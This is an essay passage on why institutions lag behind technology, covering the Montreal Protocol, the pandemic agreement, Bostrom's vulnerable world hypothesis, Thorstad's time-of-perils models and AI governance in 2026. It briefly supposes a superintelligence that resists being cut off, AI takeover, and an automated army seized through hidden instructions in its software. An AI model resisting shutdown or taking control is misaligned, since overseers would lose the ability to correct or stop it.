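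Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after scientists warned that it was in danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out, and every country has since joined.

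Several things made this case faster, and few had much to do with altruism. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes instead. The largest producer, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The harm included skin cancer among voters in rich countries, and American officials calculated that the benefits of limits to the United States would far exceed the costs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could not profit by refusing to sign. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. The first cuts were modest, but the treaty required regular reviews, which let governments tighten it as the evidence improved. Efforts to limit climate change lack most of these advantages, since fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Governments that signed a climate convention in 1992 have still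 not brought global emissions down.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how far institutions can fall behind science. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and people were receiving tested vaccines that December. The World Health Organization (WHO) also declared an emergency in January 2020, but its member states did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 20 May 2025, more than five years later. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding.

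The pandemic agreement is still not in operation. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, it cannot take effect without an annex that governments have failed to agree on since July 2025. The annex covers sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, insisted that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must carry equal weight. Their proposal would keep samples and data under the control of the countries or regions where they originate, and require manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. The head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged negotiators to settle for a system that works and improve it later.

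After a round of talks in September 2026, some delegations agreed that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. If governments meet it, they will finish seven years after the emergency began, and national ratifications will take longer still.

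A demand for justice is one of the things slowing the agreement down, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on a lack of moral concern. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and poorer countries are holding out for a guarantee that this won't happen again. People with stronger moral convictions may take longer to reach a deal, especially if they disagree about what is fair.

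### Disasters and near misses

Some people hope that a moderate disaster would frighten humanity into maturing morally. The best evidence for this is the years after 1945, when reforms came faster than any in the table. The United Nations began work within months of the war's end, and an international court tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted both the Genocide Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in 1949 governments extended the Geneva Conventions to protect civilians in wartime.

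However, much of the preparation came before the war ended. Allied officials drafted the structure of the United Nations in 1944, and the Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin had been trying to outlaw the destruction of whole peoples since 1933. The war discredited the alternatives and left a few victorious governments with the power to carry out existing plans. It also killed at least 60 million people. The Genocide Convention did not save the victims in Cambodia or Rwanda.

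Other shocks have made people crueller or less free. During the Black Death, mobs massacred Jews, whom they accused of poisoning wells. The Nazis won under 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Great Depression had put millions out of work. Hitler's new government suspended civil liberties the day after an arsonist burned the parliament building in February 1933. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them its own citizens, and Congress apologised only in 1988. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament responded to COVID-19 by letting the prime minister rule by decree with no fixed end date. It withdrew that power in June, but new emergency powers followed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments give back only part of the power they take in a crisis,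 a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

Fear can also undo reforms that looked secure. The international campaign against landmines, founded in 1992, had won a treaty banning them by 1997, one of the fastest successes on record. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, that they would leave the treaty. Their governments had a military reason, since mines slow an invading army, but the case fits Buchanan and Powell's view that people become less inclusive under threat.

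In most of these cases, people built better institutions once the danger had passed and a plan was ready, but turned on outsiders or accepted strong rulers while they still felt threatened. A handful of examples can't establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, though, a single terrible pandemic might lead to reform once it ended, while a series of attacks with engineered viruses would more likely lead to repression.

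People can learn the same lesson from a near miss, with far less harm. Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications link and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But people can learn only from the near misses they hear about. The outside world did not find out until 2002 how close the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had come to firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, so that incident could not influence the treaties of the 1960s.

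### Why rules tend to arrive late

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*. He distinguished material culture, such as tools, machines and buildings, from the customs, beliefs and laws through which people adapt to it. An invention changes the material side first, and social problems build up until the rest adjusts. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but the courts kept applying rules from the age of hand tools, which usually required injured workers to prove that the employer was at fault. Most states introduced automatic compensation only in the 1910s, about forty years later.

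People disagree about what a new technology requires of the law, and part of the "lag" is the time they spend arguing about it. The word implies that everyone already knew how the law had to change and was merely slow to change it. Governments also shape technology by funding some inventions and banning others, whereas the idea of lag implies that society can only follow technology.

A lag matters more when the technology changes quickly. Factory machines changed slowly and injured people a few at a time, so a law that came forty years late still fitted the problem. If institutions need ten years to respond to a technology that is transformed every two, their rules will be five generations out of date when they take effect, unless lawmakers make them general enough to cover machines that nobody has built yet. AI that sped up research would further shorten the time between these changes.

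Acting earlier is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because of what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy," he wrote, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", because people can't predict a new technology's effects. By the time they understand the effects, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923 and remained on sale for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

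The dilemma is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from theory before anyone had measured the damage, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct later, and to avoid depending on any one of them so heavily that they can't give it up. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, applied a similar idea to AI at a summit in November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she wanted the ability to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of buying it, though she also warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". A cut-off works only while people can do without the system and the system does not resist, and superintelligence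 could end both conditions.

### How AI governance compares

The first AI laws came quickly by historical standards. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, although they deal with political censorship as well as safety. In the European Union, the technology changed while the AI Act was still being written. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before the public had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. South Korea's general AI law came into force in January 2026.

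In the United States, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December, the same month President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026, Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

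Political attention has grown much faster than binding rules. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of the most advanced models. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

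The signatories of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promise common methods for evaluating models, ways to share warnings of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The wording on outside testing is weaker, and gives companies a good deal of discretion by committing them to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

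Two weeks later, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. He asked governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The formal appeal asked them only to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. He also wanted countries to be open about serious incidents and near misses, the kind of information that stayed secret for forty years in the case of B-59.

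The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. But the history is less comforting, because the United States did not require proof that new medicines were safe until 1938, the year after a poisonous syrup killed about a hundred people.

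A one-year deadline is ambitious, but it has a partial precedent. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987, but they had been discussing the ozone layer under UN auspices since 1982 and already had a general convention to build on. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. AI negotiators have voluntary declarations and a new UN scientific panel to build on, but no treaty with worldwide membership. At the first UN dialogue on governing AI, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of the subject.

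Suppose we count from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. A binding global agreement on AI would come in 2036 at the pace of the ozone agreement, and in 2041 at the pace of the nuclear test ban. A framework by the end of 2027 would come much sooner than either. Whether that would be soon enough depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it is decades away, even the slower pace might be fast enough. If it is one or two years away, which is Amodei's shortest estimate, governments would have to move faster than they did in any of these cases, or delay the technology.

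AI has some of the features that helped efforts to protect the ozone layer. A few companies build the most advanced models, and several of their leaders have asked for a slowdown. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, and nobody has an equally profitable substitute for more capable AI. The trade restrictions also worked because the United States and the European Community were both in the treaty, and neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris Call.

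## Can humanity survive long enough to become wiser?

People have usually made technology safer by learning from accidents, which is cruel but can be very effective. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell roughly fortyfold between the 1970s and about 2020, largely because airlines and regulators acted on what crash investigators found. Learning from accidents works as long as each one is small compared with the society that has to learn from it.

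An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. In an early paper, *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people's attitudes to risk come from long experience of dangers such as wild animals, epidemics and wars. These happened many times, and humanity survived even the worst. He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from rare comet or asteroid impacts, so people have had little time to develop habits or institutions for dealing with them.

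The lack of past catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a thousand planets each had a 20% risk of extinction every century and another thousand each had a 0.1% risk, about 107 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. Historians on all the inhabited planets would find the same record of survival, whichever risk their planet had faced.

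### What near misses can teach

Near misses are the best substitute for experience. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the force was 15 megatons. The fallout led Nehru to call for a halt to nuclear testing.

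In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares this mistake about lithium with an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. It was lucky that the scientists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

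A near miss can expose a particular fault or show that experts are too sure of their figures, but it can't show how likely the disaster was. If there were twenty nuclear close calls during the Cold War and each had a 1% chance of ending in war, the total risk was 18%. At 10% each, it was 88%. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that puts the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50%, but he also cites two prominent scholars, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who hold that the danger was always very low. An optimist can point out that somebody stopped the escalation every time, but the person who did so on the submarine B-59 was aboard by chance.

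People may also learn the wrong lesson from near misses. On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made NASA's managers more willing to fly with the fault. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, and all seven crew members died. And people have no near misses to study for a weapon that nobody has built yet.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

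Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

He asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that then. Suppose instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Other physicists would soon have discovered the method, and no government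 could have confiscated all the world's glass and batteries. Nearly everyone would have chosen not to use it, but a few people would have done so out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and that would have been enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the world's present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have widely varying motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines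 devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade, so a world can be vulnerable without facing an existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and moral improvement would help with some much more than others.

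| Kind | Example | Source of the danger | Effect of better motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easily made nuclear bombs | A few people who want destruction | Very small |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that would disarm the enemy | A few powerful states with reason to attack | Possibly large |
| Type 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of people who each do a little harm for some benefit | Small, unless the benefit is small too |
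| Type 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | An accident that careful people failed to foresee | None |

For Type 1, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose a thousand people are willing, and the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the willing to 500 helps only if the weapon requires more than 500, which is true in about 10% of cases. If the range covers six factors of ten instead of three, the figure is 5%.

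States are a more hopeful case, because there are few of them. Bostrom remarks that the ability to win by striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type 2b, he imagines an action that slightly raises a person's income but ruins civilisation if half of humanity takes it, and he suspects that a gain of less than 1% would tempt that many people. If people became twice as resistant to temptation, they would be safe from a gain of 1.5% but not 3%.

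### Surveillance and world government

Since Bostrom doubts that people can stop inventing or change their motives enough, he focuses on institutions. One remedy is policing that could stop almost every attempt at mass destruction. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. This would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. The other remedy is a global authority that could stop states from using ruinous weapons and make each of them police its own people. Bostrom argues that both may have to exist before the danger appears, because a blogger might work out how to misuse a published discovery within days, and governments that feared nuclear war for decades still did not disarm.

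The main objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that these remedies could cause a catastrophe of their own. A system that can stop any crime can also suppress any opposition, so building one creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to use it for repression. If people with a bad ideology took over a world government, no rival country would remain to show that people could live differently. The result could be value lock-in, where one set of values controls the future and can no longer be revised. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes an inescapable dystopia, so such a system might only replace one existential catastrophe with another.

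Perfect policing could also stop moral development. In 1950, when Americans founded their first lasting gay rights organisation, sex between men was a crime in every state. A government that caught every offender would have caught many of the people who later changed the public's mind.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and that a system built calmly might prevent a worse one built in panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. He also lists milder measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These are much easier to defend, because they make particular disasters less likely without giving anyone control over everybody else. But he regards them as partial because they protect only against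 dangers that people have already thought of.

### The time of perils

If existential risk stayed high forever, civilisation would eventually fail, so many people who think the risk is high hope that it is temporary. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined that on many worlds life evolves, intelligence appears, and science quickly gives its inventors the power to destroy themselves. Some civilisations set limits on "what may and what must not be done" and survive the "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought that people would certainly destroy themselves if they kept gaining power without wisdom.

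In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history". He believed that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if people act wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

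Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the part from natural causes at one in ten thousand. He argues that such a dangerous period has to be short, because people will either bring the risk down or succumb to it. At one in six a century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is under 3%. He is right that the period must be short, but that doesn't make survival any more likely. The time of perils hypothesis is the stronger claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the period. Sagan and Ord attribute that fall to growing wisdom.

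### What is a safer century worth?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher risk of extinction makes reducing that risk more valuable only if the danger is temporary. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.

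Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, people survive this century. They then have its value, v, and face exactly the same prospects as before, worth V. So:

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Subtracting (1 − r)V from both sides gives rV = (1 − r)v, and dividing by r gives:

V = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but humanity can expect a shorter future if it survives the century, and the two effects cancel exactly.

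If v = 1 and r = 20%, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk guarantees this century and leaves 4 more expected centuries after it, so the total rises to 5, a gain of 1. With a risk of 2%, the total rises from 49 to 50, which is also a gain of 1.

A gain of 1 is substantial, since it represents a hundred years of life for the whole world. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of its size would be worth a year of everybody's life. But even a gain of 1 is far below the astronomical value that some philosophers claim for reducing existential risk. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth of its size might do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty.

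Thorstad tries several changes to the model, but high risk keeps the gains modest. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a 20% risk for one century gains 5 times the first century's value, up from 1 without growth. Without growth, halving the risk in every century also gains only 5 times that value. Removing a fixed amount of risk, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times more in a world with a 0.2% risk per century than in one with a 20% risk.

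The result is very different if the danger ends. Suppose that the risk stays at 20% for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls to 0.01%. Once people are safe, their future is worth 0.9999/0.0001, or almost 10,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk adds 20 percentage points to the chance of surviving it, but people still have to survive the remaining dangerous centuries to reach safety. If the danger lasts two centuries, the gain is about 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 1,600 centuries. If it lasts twenty, people have to survive nineteen more centuries at 80% each, and their chance of doing so is only 1.4%. The gain is then about 29 from the safe period and 1 from the dangerous centuries, or 30 in all.

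The table gives the gain from removing all of this century's risk, in centuries of human life.

| Perilous centuries, counting this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 | 4 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

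The case for extraordinary efforts depends on the risk soon falling to almost zero, though it need not fall all at once. If the risk halves every century from 20% until it reaches 0.01%, removing this century's risk adds about 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future, about the same as if the peril lasted two centuries. If the risk falls slowly, from one in five this century to one in six in the next, one in seven after that and so on, the gain is only about 12 centuries, even counting the next hundred million years.

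The model also suggests a different priority, which is to end the perils sooner. If they would otherwise last twenty centuries, the whole future is worth about 119. Removing this century's risk raises that to about 149, while ending the perils after two centuries would raise it to about 6,400. Making people wiser that much sooner would therefore do far more good than making a single century safe, though it is much harder to know how.

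### Will wisdom grow enough?

Thorstad doubts that humanity will become wise enough to greatly reduce the risk. People would have to make the world 2,000 times safer to cut it from 20% to 0.01%. Those who think the risk is high blame powerful technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful, so by their own reasoning the risk should rise. He also objects that Sagan and Ord don't explain what wisdom consists of or why it should grow so much.

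Ord answers that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues that its members lack, such as patience, prudence and unity. This is mostly a hope about institutions rather than individual motives. Thorstad accepts that such virtues might grow but thinks their effect would be too small. For example, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people suffers only a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so a government that represented everyone would care at most twenty times as much about preventing one, which is a large increase but far less than 2,000-fold.

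This calculation measures how much more a united world would care about survival, but leaves out how much more it could do. Two countries in an arms race may both care a great deal about survival and still be unable to stop. A common authority could end the race, which is why Bostrom considers the problem trivial once effective global government exists. Thorstad is more convincing when he suggests that voters would reject a government much more patient than themselves. Voters do tolerate some institutions more patient than themselves, such as independent central banks, but those rarely require great sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now.

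History gives some support to both sides. The fortyfold improvement in air safety shows that institutions can greatly reduce a danger within one lifetime. But they did it by studying crashes, a method that can't work for extinction. Reforms after smaller disasters may help, though some shocks have made societies less free.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because a small chance of enormous stakes is enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and then give way to a risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. Removing this century's risk then gains 0.01 × 1,600 + 0.99 × 1, or about 17. With a 10% chance of safety the gain is 161, and with a 0.1% chance it is 2.6. The argument requires some chance that the risk will fall. Uncertainty about the level of a constant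 risk doesn't change the gain, which is fv at every level.

Thorstad answered in 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, calling this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it doesn't address his claims that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and lacks evidence. He is right that a number like 1% needs some defence, but so does a number far below 1%, which requires great confidence about the technology and politics of the next few centuries. Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in 2022, while *High risk, low reward* describes the arguments for it only as inconclusive. His models show that people who believe risk is high can't just assume that reducing it is enormously valuable, but they don't show that the value is low.

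### Other ways to become safer

Humanity's survival may not depend on wisdom alone. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle other worlds, since a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on only one. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up a tiny share of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. He thinks that an AI able to take over the Earth would probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars, and that terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth could probably send their pathogen to the other planets. Settlements in distant star systems might have years of warning, but building them would take many thousands of years. Other critics fear that settlements would bring new wars.

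In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they spread widely. How much this helps depends on whether the same disaster can reach every settlement. If six independent settlements each had a 20% risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be under 0.01%. But if there were also a 2% chance of a disaster that reached them all, the total risk would be at least 2%, however many settlements people built. In the example with two centuries of peril, removing this century's risk would then gain about 8 instead of 1,600. Settlement could protect humanity well from a nuclear war on Earth, but much less from a hostile superintelligence.

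Protective technology could help sooner. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin". He points out that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what people already have. A virus that would devastate one population may do little in another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if an effective shield had come first. Developing the right protections first may therefore make an otherwise catastrophic discovery less harmful. Bostrom recommends speeding up defences, such as better air filters and monitoring of disease outbreaks, while slowing the most dangerous research.

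This seems the most practical of the replies, because it requires only good judgement about which inventions to fund first. But Nielsen thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop, and some defences are themselves dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people could also use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. In some economic growth models, richer societies spend enough on safety to bring the risk close to zero, but Thorstad doubts that real societies will spend as wisely.

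He leaves aside the possibility of AI ending the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. If that happened this century and left a risk of 0.01%, removing this century's danger would be worth 2,000 centuries of human life, the highest figure in the table. But such an authority would be the single point of failure that critics of world government worry about, and people might have only a few years to decide whose values it should serve.

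## How fast could the world change once AI does the research?

The time available for such decisions would depend on how fast the world changed once AI took over research, which is a separate question from when that happens. A gradual transition could begin next year, and a very abrupt one could begin in 2060.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen in ten years or less. This acceleration might begin with an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

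### The last century in ten years

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such rapid change might be like. In that decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. As the European empires break up, thirty new states write constitutions within a year.

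If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". Many of the president's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and he chose a naval blockade only after several days of argument.

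### Why deliberation would fall behind

If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, the same history would take less time. But people can't think, argue or learn ten times faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration". They compare it to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a fixed schedule, they note that in 2020 American regulators held their key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice.

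The British campaign against slavery took 46 years. To keep pace with technology moving ten times faster, it would have had to succeed in 4.6 years, less than the five-year maximum term of a modern British parliament. The seven-year gap in the abolition committee's meetings would have had to shrink to about eight months. Some kinds of change can't speed up this much. Public opinion shifts partly because younger people replace older ones, and little of that replacement happens in 4.6 years.

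If technology advanced faster, society would face more unsettled moral questions at once, though no single reform would become more urgent, since a year of slavery is just as bad whatever else people are inventing. Suppose new technology raises one serious moral question every ten years and society takes 46 years to settle each. Four or five questions will be open at any time. If a new one came up every year instead, 46 would be open at once, all competing for the attention of the same voters and legislators. Society would have to settle each in 4.6 years to keep the number open at four or five.

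Abolition is a slow case to compare against. Governments have sometimes acted much faster, as they did on the ozone layer, though conditions then were unusually favourable. AI advisers might also speed up deliberation, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the advice.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect the value of present and future life. They list ten:

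- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- concentration of power
- value lock-in
- AI agents and digital minds
- the governance of space
- new competitive pressures
- disruption of the ways people form beliefs
- abundance
- "unknown unknowns"

Concentration of power is mainly a problem for institutions. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to obey or change sides. A ruler with a robot army that always obeyed him would no longer need these people's consent. An automated submarine would have no officer like Arkhipov to refuse an order, and could refuse one itself only if its designers had provided for that. Plotters could also seize an automated army through hidden instructions in its software, or a company with advanced factories could build its own.

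Rapid growth could concentrate wealth and power even if nobody staged a coup. A country one year ahead of another on the same growth path is 3.5% richer if their economies double every 20 years, but twice as rich if they double every year. If machines did most of the work, income would also go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and other people could no longer catch up by working hard.

Digital minds would require a change in shared moral views. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they can suffer. Even a complete science of consciousness would not settle what counts as death for a digital being that can be copied and restored from stored memory, how much weight the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies should have, or which preferences its makers may give it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect customers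 to want companions and convincing imitations of dead relatives, so companies will probably build AIs that act as if they have feelings whether or not they do. Unlike the British abolitionists, who knew that enslaved people suffered, people would first have to work out which digital minds, if any, can suffer.

### How much research would it take?

The argument for such rapid change starts with the fact that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. They base this on the computing power available to run AI growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability falling about tenfold. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, since a 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The ratio is only about 80 if we compare doubling times, which are two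 and a half months for AI effort and 18 years for human effort. By either measure, once AI contributed as much as people did, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and those who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year.

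A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. It ignores duplication and assumes that a given amount of research brings the same progress whether it takes a century or ten years. If research effort kept growing at 4% a year, the next hundred years would include as much research as about 1,260 years at today's level. Fitting that into ten years would require effort to almost double every year. The table applies the same method to other growth rates.

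| Growth in research effort | Increase over ten years | Progress in ten years, measured at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.5-fold | 10 years |
| Doubling every two years | 32-fold | 38 years |
| Doubling every year | 1,000-fold | 104 years |
| Fivefold every year | 10 million-fold | 316 years |
| 25-fold every year | 100 trillion-fold | 708 years |

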